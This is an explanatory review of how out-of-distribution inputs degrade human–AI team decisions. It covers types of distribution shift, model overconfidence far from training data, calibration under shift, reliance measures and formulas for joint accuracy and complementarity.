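# Out-of-distribution inputs in human–AI collaboration: how unfamiliar data breaks joint performance

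## What is an unfamiliar input, and when has a human–AI team failed on one?

A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rules from examples, called training data. Developers collect past cases with the right answers and adjust the model until its outputs match those answers. An out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar, input is a case that differs from the training data in a way that matters for the model's predictions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a sign reader for European cars that encounters a Chinese traffic sign.

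Models tend to make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and in many settings a person sees the model's output before making the final decision. A doctor looks at the model's reading of a scan, or a judge sees a risk score before deciding on bail. The person may catch the model's error, or may give up a correct opinion because of it. For a long time, researchers studied the model's errors and the person's response separately. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, described their experiments as the first to study human–AI decisions on out-of-distribution data.

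### Three ways for a distribution to shift

The training distribution is the joint probability p(x, y) of an input x and its correct answer y. It describes how often each kind of input appears in the training data, and with which answer. An input is in-distribution, or familiar, if it comes from that distribution. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) counts test data as out-of-distribution whenever their joint distribution differs from that of the training data. This definition applies to a whole batch of data rather than to single inputs, so experimenters choose which inputs to count as out-of-distribution. Liu and colleagues trained a model on defendants aged 25 or over to predict who would violate the terms of pretrial release, and treated everyone under 25 as out-of-distribution.

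The joint probability can be factored as either p(x) · p(y|x) or p(y) · p(x|y), where the bar means "given". A table in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists each common type of distribution shift as a change in one factor while the other stays fixed. The everyday examples below come from the chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*.

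In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, p(y|x), does not. For example, a model trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs may then have to classify cartoons, which look different but are labeled the same way.

In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. For example, a disease may become rarer while its symptoms stay the same. This also changes p(y|x), as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains, and the effect can be large. Suppose a cough appears in 90% of people with some illness and 10% of people without it. If 10% of people have the illness, a coughing patient has a 50% chance of having it. If 1% have it, the chance is about 8%.

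In concept shift, the correct answer for a given input changes, so p(y|x) changes, and in the pure case p(x) stays the same. Americans call the same soft drink by different names in different regions, so a translation system that is right in one state is wrong in another. Revised criteria for a mental illness have the same effect on a diagnostic model. In the textbook's extreme case, the correct label for every "cat" picture becomes "dog" overnight, while the pictures stay the same. A tool that looks only at inputs cannot detect such a change.

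These definitions assume that old and new inputs overlap. If the training data contain nothing like the new input, there is no old value of p(y|x) to compare with the new one, and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that existing definitions of a change in p(y|x) then break down. The paper instead matches new inputs to training inputs by optimal transport, which pairs up two distributions so that the total distance between paired points is as small as possible, and defines the change in labelling over the matched pairs. This makes concept shift well defined in such cases, but its size then depends on how one chooses to measure distance between inputs, which seems hard to avoid.

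### Odd cases, drift and missing labels

A model can fail on a rare road sign that appears in only a handful of training images, even when the roads have not changed. The sign lies at the edge of what the training data covered, and a monthly average can hide a single case like this. Drift is distribution shift that develops over time while a system is in use. Dive into Deep Learning mentions traffic cameras whose lenses slowly wear, and spam filters that face messages rewritten to get past them. A program that scores inputs one at a time can miss drift altogether, because each input may look ordinary. With a worn lens, today's picture looks almost exactly like yesterday's, and only a comparison across months shows the trend. Similarly, when a disease becomes rarer, every single patient may still look ordinary.

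Another distinction is between a familiar kind of thing under new conditions and a kind of thing for which the model has no label. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as two independent axes. A car photographed at night belongs to a category the model already has, so the model can still label it correctly. If "bicycle" is not one of the model's labels, any label it gives a bicycle will be wrong. In the notation of *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), the new labels had p(y) = 0 in training. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that a model should handle the car at night but flag the bicycle.

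The terminology is inconsistent. Computer-vision papers usually call the arrival of new categories "semantic shift", but Hodge and colleagues classify it as label shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* uses "semantic shift" for a changed relation between input and answer.

### Unfamiliar to which model, and for what?

An input is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular model's training data. The Chinese sign would be routine for a model trained in China. Hodge and colleagues also describe a cleaning robot and a delivery robot that work in the same hospital corridors but encounter different distributions because they do different jobs. An input that is unfamiliar to the model may also be familiar to the person, or the reverse. A driver who grew up in Chengdu reads the sign at a glance, and an X-ray that baffles a junior doctor may closely resemble thousands in the training data.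 A team gains most from its human member when the model's unfamiliar cases are easy for the person, but there is no general reason to expect that they will be.

A model can also be right about an unfamiliar case. In the pretrial data of Liu and colleagues, the model was correct for 68.4% of familiar defendants and about 58% of the unfamiliar ones, who were under 25, on a test where guessing gives 50%. Since the task had only two possible answers, a participant who rejected all advice about young defendants would have been right only about 42% of the time.

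A model can also fail on familiar inputs. Hodge and colleagues describe regions well inside the training data where a model errs because of how its developers built or tuned it. A model can also be uncertain about a familiar case because the case is ambiguous. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticises a popular family of detection methods for equating high uncertainty with being out-of-distribution.

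*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) defines the goal of detection as filtering out cases that the model cannot predict properly, whatever their origin. For someone deciding whether to follow advice, this is surely a more useful target than unfamiliarity. But at the moment of decision, nobody can observe whether the model is wrong, whereas a program can at least estimate how unfamiliar the input is.

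### Who decides

How an unfamiliar input affects a human–AI team depends on how the human and the AI divide the work. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) uses an online forum as its running example, where each message is either flagged for moderation or left alone.

- **The AI advises and the person decides.** A moderator sees the message along with the model's prediction, and accepts or rejects that prediction. Most experiments on human–AI decisions use some version of this.
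- **The AI decides and defers some cases.** The model handles most messages itself and passes the rest to a moderator. In the version called learning to defer, which *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (2024) describes, the model hands over cases with a high degree of uncertainty, and training covers the handing-over as well as the classifying.
- **The AI acts and the person supervises.** The model flags and removes messages by default, while a moderator watches and can step in.

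*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts Baum and Laux's taxonomy. In it, a person is "in the loop" when the process cannot produce an output without them, as with an adviser's client, and "on the loop" when they stand outside the normal chain but can prevent, modify or override its results, as a supervisor can. Being in the loop does not guarantee oversight. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) requires an overseer to be systematically prepared to monitor and intervene, and in a position to do so, so a moderator who clicks "accept" on everything is in the loop but is not providing oversight.

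Suppose a new slang term for self-harm appears on the forum. Under advice, the moderator reads the message regardless of the model's output. Under deferral, the moderator reads it only if the model's uncertainty is high, and models are often confident on unfamiliar inputs. Under supervision, someone has to be watching at the right moment. Another arrangement, described in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), treats the person and the AI as equals and uses a rule to choose between their answers, such as taking the more confident one.

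### Measuring the pair

Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions by the person and the AI together that are correct. A team shows complementary performance when its joint accuracy is higher than that of either the person or the AI alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) applied this test to AI explanations. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity relative to a task and a dataset, so a team can have it on one set of cases and lack it on another. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) allows for separate error rates for each type or region of cases. A hospital's human–AI team may do well overall and still do poorly on the 5% of cases that are unfamiliar.

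Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. People sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice.

Over-reliance and under-reliance are hard to count. If a doctor and a model both diagnose pneumonia, the doctor may have followed the model or reached the diagnosis independently, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that simple agreement rates cannot distinguish these cases. One solution is to record the person's answer before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues that compares the first answer, the advice and the final answer.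 A person over-relies by switching from a correct answer after seeing wrong advice, and under-relies by keeping a wrong answer after seeing correct advice.

Measured overreliance also depends on the denominator. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports overreliance on 1.7% of the occasions when people were initially correct and underreliance on 3.9% of the opportunities for help. If a study instead counts wrong advice followed as a share of all decisions, its overreliance rate will rise whenever the model errs more often, as models do on unfamiliar inputs, even if people behave exactly as before.

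Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a model gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence each, about eighty should be correct. The same test applies to people's confidence in their own answers.

### Two standards of failure

A team can fail by doing worse than the person alone or, by a tougher standard, worse than the better of its two members. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call success on the first standard "human augmentation" and success on the second "human–AI synergy".

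An earlier experiment, which used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for several tasks, illustrates the difference. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73%, and the team 69%. The team did 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than its better member, the AI. On identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the team 90%, so the team beat both.

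The hotel pattern is the usual one. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, measuring each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g). Teams beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better member, human or AI, by 0.23. Their update for generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better member. AI agents carried out that review and humans audited only 30 papers at each stage, so its exact figures deserve some caution, though their direction matches the earlier results. Only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes come from comparisons that also tested the AI alone, so most of this research cannot show whether a team did worse than its better member.

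The standard for judging a human–AI team depends on the alternative. Where law or ethics requires a human decision, the AI can't work alone, so the team should be judged by whether the AI's advice helps the person. Where full automation is possible, a team that performs worse than the AI alone is making more errors because a human is involved.

Unfamiliar inputs complicate the choice because they can change which member of the team is more accurate. Most of the experiments that Liu and colleagues reviewed had split a single dataset at random into training and test cases, so the AI was tested only on familiar inputs. The AI's accuracy falls on unfamiliar inputs, which also lowers the score a team needs to beat it. Suppose a person working alone is right 60% of the time on both kinds of case. The AI scores 68% on familiar cases and 58% on unfamiliar ones, and the team scores 64% and 59%. The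 team trails the AI by 4 points on familiar cases and leads it by 1 on unfamiliar ones, but the team's own accuracy has fallen by 5 points and is now lower than the person's alone.

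## Why do models fail on unfamiliar inputs, often with high confidence?

Training directly constrains a model's outputs only where there are training data. Suppose every training example has an input x between 0 and 10 and a correct answer equal to x. One model computes f(x) = x. Another computes g(x) = x + 3·max(0, x − 10). The extra term is zero up to x = 10, so both models are perfect on the training data and would be perfect on new test data from the same range. At x = 20, the first model outputs 20 and the second outputs 50, and the training data provide no basis for choosing between them.

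Which of the two a developer gets depends on the model's design and training procedure. Most designs favour simple functions over complicated ones. This often works, but it relies on an assumption about inputs outside the training data that is sometimes wrong.

Training sets also often lack situations that, as Hodge and colleagues point out, are too expensive or too dangerous to record. The developers of a self-driving car will have plenty of footage of dry, empty roads and very little of children running into traffic. Other gaps appear after training, for example when the fog is thicker than the designers planned for. Hodge and colleagues also mention a temperature module that works in Celsius inside a system that uses Fahrenheit. A hot day of 30°C then reaches the model as 30°F, a familiar number that is wrong for the weather that day.

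### Cues that work only in the training data

A model can also fail because it has learned a cue that predicts the answer only in the training data. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

In an invented example, hospital A takes very sick patients, and 900 of its 1,000 chest X-rays show pneumonia, compared with only 50 of 1,000 at hospital B. The machine at hospital A prints a small letter in the corner of every image. A model could ignore the lungs and label an image "pneumonia" whenever it has the letter. It would be right on 900 images from A and 950 from B, or 92.5% of the total. The letter is easier to learn than the signs of pneumonia because it always looks the same, while pneumonia looks different from patient to patient.

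If the developers test the model on other images from the same two hospitals, they will again measure about 92.5% accuracy. Then hospital C buys the same machine as A. Only 10% of its patients have pneumonia, but every image carries the letter, so the model labels every image as pneumonia and is right 10% of the time. In the training data, 90% of the images with the letter showed pneumonia, so a model calibrated on that data would assign 90% confidence to each of these predictions, which is 80 percentage points too high at hospital C.

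A real model would probably use the appearance of the lungs as well as the letter, so its accuracy would fall less. But the example shows why shortcuts are hard to spot. Pneumonia looks the same at all three hospitals, and a radiologist would find nothing odd about the images from hospital C. Only the relation between the letter and the disease has changed, which affects only a model that relies on the letter.

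### How confidence can rise as inputs grow stranger

The usual way of computing a model's confidence does not guarantee that confidence will fall as inputs move away from the training data.

A model that chooses between two answers computes a score z, called a logit, and converts it into a probability with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 gives 50%, a logit of 1 gives 73%, and a logit of 10 gives 99.995%.

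A very simple model might judge whether a lump is malignant from its size alone, with a logit equal to the size in centimetres minus 2, which puts the boundary between the two answers at 2 cm. For a 3 cm lump, the logit is 1 and the model is 73% confident that the lump is malignant. For a 12 cm lump, the logit is 10 and the model is 99.995% confident, even if every lump in the training data measured between 1 and 3 cm. The 12 cm lump may be some other condition, or a nurse may have left out the decimal point in 1.2, for which the model would have given a probability of 31%. The model is so confident because its formula depends only on how far an input lies from the boundary, not on how far it lies from the training data, and an absurd input can be very far from the boundary.

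Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of neural networks behaves in the same way, even though their scores are much more complicated. A ReLU is the function max(0, t), used in g(x) above. A network built from ReLUs divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. With more than two classes, the network turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function. The confidence in class k is e^(f_k) divided by the sum of e^(f_r) over all classes r, where f_k is the logit for class k.

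The proof multiplies an input x by a growing number α, which moves the input outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line cannot leave one and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The class whose logit has the highest rate pulls further ahead of the others, and its softmax confidence approaches 100%.

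Under the full theorem, for almost any x and any ε > 0, there is an α and a class k such that the network's confidence in k at the input αx is at least 1 − ε. The exceptions are the rare directions in which two classes tie for the highest rate. The theorem also requires that no two classes have logits with identical slopes within any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition that a normally trained network would hardly ever violate. The proof covers ReLU networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, but it does not extend to the many newer networks that use other functions in place of the ReLU.

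It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, but image pixels have a maximum brightness. So Hein and colleagues tested what happens in practice by scaling up images of random noise until the network assigned 99.9% confidence to some answer. The median scaling factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. They then forced the scaled images back into the valid range of brightness, and in all four networks they tested, more than 98% of these noise images still received over 95% confidence.

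Real photographs from another dataset are a less extreme test, and closer to what a human–AI team would meet. A network trained to recognise ten kinds of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 94.9% on ordinary test images and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, where none of its ten labels could be right. Its confidence therefore carries some information about which inputs are unfamiliar, but it should have fallen by far more than about 15 points.

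Some classifiers become less confident far from their training data. Hein and colleagues also analysed an older design, the radial basis function network, in which each training example adds to the scores in proportion to e^(−γd²), where d is its distance from the new input and γ is a constant. Far from all the training examples, every score shrinks towards zero, and each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. They described finding a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee as an important open problem. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the logits by a constant, does not fix overconfidence in networks whose logits grow without limit, because the divided logits still grow without limit.

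They found a training method that partly helped. They added noise images to the training data and trained the network to spread its confidence evenly across all labels for these images and their most misleading variants. Average confidence on the house numbers fell from 80.0% to 26.3%, but on photographs of other everyday objects and animals it stayed at 76.4%. The method worked on images that looked nothing like the training data, but not on those that looked fairly similar. This limits its use in medicine, where a doctor is much more likely to see a patient who differs slightly from those in the training data than an entirely unrelated image.

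### What happens as the shift grows

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group a model's predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A value of 0.10 means that confidence is too high or too low by an average of 10 percentage points.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large comparison of how calibration error changes under shift. They tested standard image classifiers on images distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five levels of intensity. They also tested models that classify news topics and predict clicks on advertisements. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift grew, whichever method they used to estimate uncertainty. For an ordinary network trained on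 ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the median calibration error across the distorted test sets was 0.102, and on the worst quarter of them it was 0.164 or more. Averaging the outputs of an ensemble of ten separately trained networks reduced these figures to 0.032 and 0.053.

Their hardest test used DNA sequences. The models had learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria, and the test mixed these with 60 new classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

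Newer models mostly still behave this way. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image encoders, which are large networks that convert an image into a list of numbers. They left the encoders unchanged, trained a small classifier on top of each, and simulated three kinds of degradation in satellite and aerial images, including cloud. Every encoder got worse as the degradation increased. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy on the classification tasks fell to 15%, and the models were still overconfident.

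Eight of the 16 encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images, and surprisingly, they coped worse with clouds than the encoders that had learned from everyday photographs. On two datasets where every encoder received the same colour images, both groups had almost the same calibration error without cloud, at 0.023 and 0.024. Under moderately heavy cloud, the error rose to 0.44 for the satellite encoders and 0.25 for the others. Lehmann and colleagues found a likely reason. When the images degraded, the satellite encoders' outputs changed less than those of the other encoders, although they lost just as much of the information needed for the task. The classifier that used these outputs therefore received values that still resembled those for a clear image, and its confidence stayed high.

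*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports a seemingly opposite result for newer image models. It compares three models from around 2022 with three older designs. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer models were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, was 86.2% accurate with a calibration error of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an error of only 0.038. As the distortion of the images increased, calibration error rose in the older models, as Ovadia and colleagues would have predicted, but fell in the newer ones.

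A smaller calibration gap on unfamiliar inputs is little reassurance if the model started out underconfident, because the gap can shrink simply when accuracy falls faster than confidence. Suppose a model is right 86% of the time and reports 77% confidence on average. On distorted images, its accuracy drops to 75% and its confidence to 73%, so the gap shrinks from 9 points to 2. With a larger shift, accuracy would drop below confidence and the model would become overconfident. Starting out too cautious still helps someone working with the model, because accuracy can fall somewhat before the stated confidence becomes misleading.

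However, this advantage disappeared when the task changed. Hekler and colleagues retrained some of the same designs on images of skin lesions and then distorted the images. Calibration error now rose with the error rate in every design, including the newer ones. They attribute the good calibration on ImageNet to training on huge amounts of similar photographs, not to the designs. That may be right, but the satellite encoders also trained on plenty of similar images and did not stay calibrated under cloud. The setups differ too much for either result to refute the other, but together they give reason to doubt that more training data of the same kind would solve the problem.

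*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 420 models, trained on eight tasks, under shifts that occur in real use, such as a new mammography scanner or a different way of staining tissue. Models adapted from a large pretrained network were consistently better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. A further check indicated that this was due to the pretraining and not the larger size of the networks. Ensembles, which Ovadia and colleagues had recommended six years earlier, also helped. These results are the most useful ones for a hospital because they come from real shifts. They show that some models degrade less than others, but they don't show that any model stays well calibrated.

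### Can ordinary accuracy predict accuracy under shift?

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that, across many models, those with higher accuracy on familiar data also had higher accuracy on unfamiliar data. The relationship was strong and held for several kinds of shift, including shifts in satellite images and wildlife photographs, and across different model designs, training set sizes and lengths of training. Accuracy on familiar data, which is usually all a buyer knows, can therefore help in choosing between two models.

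This strong correlation does not rule out a large drop in accuracy. If one model falls from 95% to 80% and another from 85% to 65%, the first is still more accurate, but both have become much less reliable. The correlation also concerns only accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues found that better accuracy and calibration on familiar data did not usually lead to better calibration under shift. The buyer may well pick the more accurate model and still be unable to trust its stated confidence.

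Miller and colleagues also found cases where the relationship was weaker, among them some artificial distortions of small photographs and a dataset of tissue images from different hospitals. Lehmann and colleagues report a recent and fairly serious case. In their tests, the ranking of encoders on clean images predicted the ranking on degraded images less well as the degradation grew more severe, and by the third level of severity it predicted very little. This may differ from Miller and colleagues' satellite result partly because Lehmann and colleagues simulated their shift, and partly because of the models they chose. Some of the 16 encoders were almost equally good on clean images, so a small disturbance could change their order. A correlation is much easier to find when the models range from poor to excellent. But a hospital or a mapping agency usually chooses among a few good models,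 and the clean ranking may be of little use for that choice.

### When the person is the unfamiliar input

In all the cases so far, the person and the AI both look at the unfamiliar input. When an AI acts alongside a person, the person's behaviour is also part of the AI's input, and that behaviour can be unfamiliar too.

Carroll and colleagues (2019) studied this with the video game Overcooked, in which players share a kitchen and must divide the work of preparing and serving food. Their agents, programs that choose a player's moves, had learned the game by cooperating with copies of themselves, and they did badly with human partners.

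Suppose an agent trains with a copy of itself and always puts ingredients on the left-hand counter. The copy always collects them there, so the pair works smoothly and training doesn't change the habit. A person might wait at the right-hand counter, which is just as sensible. The kitchen, recipes and scoring are the same as in training, and only the partner has changed. The habit is another kind of shortcut, because it worked with every partner in training but fails with someone who never learned it.

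Errors can also build up in a shared kitchen, whereas misreading one X-ray doesn't change the next. The person's unexpected move leads to a situation that two copies of the agent would never have produced. The agent's response is a guess, which may confuse the person and make their next move even stranger. Within a few seconds, the pair can be far from anything in the agent's training.

Training with a wider variety of partners should help, for the same reason that images from more hospitals should help a model that reads X-rays. But neither can cover every case, and someone will always play in a way that none of the training partners did. People can adapt during a game, though, and a player who notices the ingredients piling up on the left may walk over there.

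## How does a model's error become the team's error?

When a person makes the final decision, an AI's mistake becomes the team's mistake only if the person ends up agreeing with it. For a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a scan shows a fracture, a short formula gives the team's accuracy.

Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the chance that the person's final decision follows the advice when it is correct, and b the chance that it follows the advice when it is wrong. The team can be right in two ways. Either the AI is right and the person follows it, which has probability p·a, or the AI is wrong and the person rejects its advice, which has probability (1 − p)·(1 − b). The sum is the team's accuracy:

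joint accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

The second term relies on there being only two answers, so that rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. A doctor choosing among ten diagnoses can reject the AI's wrong answer and still pick another wrong one.

A single overall rate of reliance cannot replace a and b. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how widely team accuracy can vary at the same rate. If an AI is right on two-thirds of cases and a person follows it on two-thirds, the team scores 100% when the person rejects only wrong advice and 33.3% when the person rejects only correct advice.

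### A worked example

Suppose an AI is right on 90% of familiar cases, and a person working alone is right on 80%. If the person follows 95% of the AI's correct advice and 60% of its wrong advice, the team is right on 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 89.5% of cases.

On unfamiliar cases, the AI's accuracy falls to 55%. The person finds these cases only slightly harder and would score 75% alone. If the person follows the advice as before, the team scores 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 70.3%, almost five points below the person alone. Whether reliance stays the same on such cases has to be tested experimentally.

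The last column of the table assumes that one case in ten is unfamiliar.

| | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90.0% | 55.0% | 86.5% |
| Person alone | 80.0% | 75.0% | 79.5% |
| Team | 89.5% | 70.3% | 87.6% |

The team does worse than the AI on familiar cases and worse than the person on unfamiliar ones. A hospital that looked only at the last column would miss this, because the team's average there is eight points above the person's and one point above the AI's, which counts as complementary performance. The team's average would stay above the person's until two-thirds of all cases were unfamiliar, so it is a poor way to detect the team's losses on those cases.

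Rewriting the formula as (1 − b) + p·(a + b − 1) shows how much the team's accuracy falls when the AI's does. Since a + b − 1 is 0.55, each point of accuracy the AI loses lowers the team's accuracy by 0.55 points. The AI's 35-point drop therefore lowered the team's accuracy by about 19 points. On the unfamiliar cases, the person would do better without advice whenever the AI's accuracy is below about 64%.

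The value b = 0.60 is in line with some experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials, and participants followed 56% to 65% of its wrong advice, depending on the interface.

### Why general caution does not help

For the team to match the person on the unfamiliar cases, b would have to fall from 0.60 to about 0.49, the value that solves 0.55 × 0.95 + 0.45 × (1 − b) = 0.75. This assumes a stays at 0.95, so the person would have to reject more wrong advice without rejecting any more correct advice.

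Someone who becomes warier will probably reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice. If a and b each fall by 11 points, to 0.84 and 0.49, the team scores 69.2%, which is lower than before. In a two-answer task, equal falls in a and b lower the team's score whenever the AI is right more than half the time, because there is more correct advice to reject than wrong advice.

The interfaces in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* mainly changed how much participants followed the AI, rather than how well they told good advice from bad. Participants followed 67.8% of correct advice with one interface and 77.4% with another, but with the second they successfully overrode only 35.4% of wrong advice, compared with 43.8% with the first.

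Overruling an AI can also do more harm than good. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed seven studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. In a study of heart traces, clinicians who disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer were right 71 times and wrong 102 times. The AI scored 70%, the clinicians alone 59%, and the team 66%. In four of the seven studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the clinicians were wrong more often than right when they overruled it, and the team did no better than the AI alone.

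### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

The quantity b includes both overreliance, where the person gives up a correct answer, and mistakes the person made before seeing the advice.

In one of the seven studies, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of growths in the bowel with the help of a real AI tool. The AI was right on 73% of the judgements, and the counts give a = 0.95 and b = 0.58, close to the values in the worked example. But in about two-thirds of the cases where endoscopists ended up agreeing with wrong advice, they had already been wrong before seeing it. Those who started with the correct answer switched to the AI's wrong one 36% of the time.

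That 36% is close to what many papers report as the acceptance of wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, measures acceptance only where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. This is a sensible measure of influence, but using it as b in the formula would overestimate joint accuracy.

To separate the two events, let h₁ be the person's accuracy before advice on cases that the AI gets right, and h₀ their accuracy before advice on cases that the AI gets wrong. The person alone scores p·h₁ + (1 − p)·h₀. Subtracting this from joint accuracy gives the effect of the advice:

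gain from advice = p·(a − h₁) − (1 − p)·(h₀ + b − 1)

The first term counts the correct answers people gain from good advice, and the second counts those they lose to bad advice. Before advice, the endoscopists were right on 86% of the cases the AI got right and 52% of those it got wrong. Good advice added about 6.2 points and bad advice took away about 2.8, for a net gain of 3.4. If the AI became less accurate while all four rates stayed the same, the net gain would fall to zero at an AI accuracy of about 55%. This figure is a rough guide at best, because a model that fails on new kinds of cases would probably also change h₀.

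The gap between h₁ and h₀ reflects error correlation, the tendency of the person and the AI to be wrong on the same cases. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) asks whether people and a model that are both 90% accurate fail on the same 10% of images or on different ones. If their errors are uncorrelated, the person is as accurate on the AI's mistakes as on everything else, but if their errors are strongly correlated, the person can correct few of those mistakes.

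In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much human and AI errors overlapped on 3,957 questions, including ones about facts and about whether an AI agent was acting safely. Unassisted groups of three people were right on 62.5% of all questions, but on only 36.7% of those the AI got wrong. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two AI models. A person is therefore a more independent check on a model than a second model is, but still far from fully independent.

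### Gaining from an AI of unknown quality

Someone who had tested the AI on many similar cases could estimate the error correlation and weigh the advice accordingly. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* does this with a statistical model that estimates the correlation between human and machine judgements from data. No such data exist for a new kind of case. Byun and Wilder (2026) asked in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* when a person can still be sure of gaining from the AI.

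They consider forecasts of a number θ, such as the effect that an experiment will find. The person's forecast is φ_H and the AI's is φ_AI. Each moves with the truth but includes a random error. They scale φ_H so that it is already the best forecast the person can make alone. The person can then add the AI's forecast with some weight w, giving φ_H + w·φ_AI. Compared with using φ_H alone, the expected squared error changes by

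w²·Var(φ_AI) − 2w·Cov(θ − φ_H, φ_AI)

Here Var is the variance, or spread, of a quantity, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. The difference θ − φ_H is the part of the truth that the person's forecast misses. The first term is the harm from adding a noisy forecast, and the second is the benefit if that forecast tracks what the person missed.

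If the person knows the covariance in the second term, almost any AI is useful. As long as the covariance is not zero, a small enough weight with the right sign makes the total negative, so the error falls (Proposition 3.7). The weight can even be negative, because an AI that errs in a known direction is also informative.

Byun and Wilder then assume that the person still knows how the two forecasts relate to each other and how accurate their own forecasts are, but no longer knows how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. This is realistic for new tasks. A scientist can get a thousand forecasts from a language model in an afternoon and compare them with her own, but she would have to run a thousand experiments to check them against the truth. If the covariance in the formula could be either positive or negative, any weight w that helps in one case hurts in the other, so only w = 0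 is safe.

Proposition 3.4 gives two conditions under which some non-zero weight is certain to help:

- Cov(φ_AI, θ) > δ for some δ > 0, so the AI's forecasts follow the truth at least to some known extent.
- Cov(φ_H, φ_AI | θ) ≤ 0, so for any given truth, the two errors are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions.

Proposition 3.6 covers errors that tend to go in the same direction. Let δ now be the lowest value of Cov(θ, φ_AI) that the person considers possible, and γ the highest possible value of the error covariance Cov(φ_H, φ_AI | θ). A positive weight that is certain to help exists if and only if

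γ < δ · Var(φ_H | θ) / Var(φ_H)

The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error. It equals 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the person's forecasts and the truth, so it is 0.36 for a person with r = 0.8. If the AI's covariance with the truth is certain to be at least 0.25, the error covariance must be below 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09 for us to be sure that the AI will help. This limit is lower for more accurate people, which makes it harder to be sure that the AI will help them. At r = 0.95, it is about 0.02.

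Byun and Wilder's equations also allow a simpler form of this condition. The AI's forecasts must have a higher covariance with the truth than with the person's forecasts, even if their covariance with the truth is as low as it could be. In the example, Cov(φ_H, φ_AI) must be below 0.25. The person can measure how closely the AI's forecasts agree with their own, but has to justify δ some other way. On an unfamiliar task, past experience supports only a low δ, and an AI whose forecasts mostly repeat the person's will not meet the condition.

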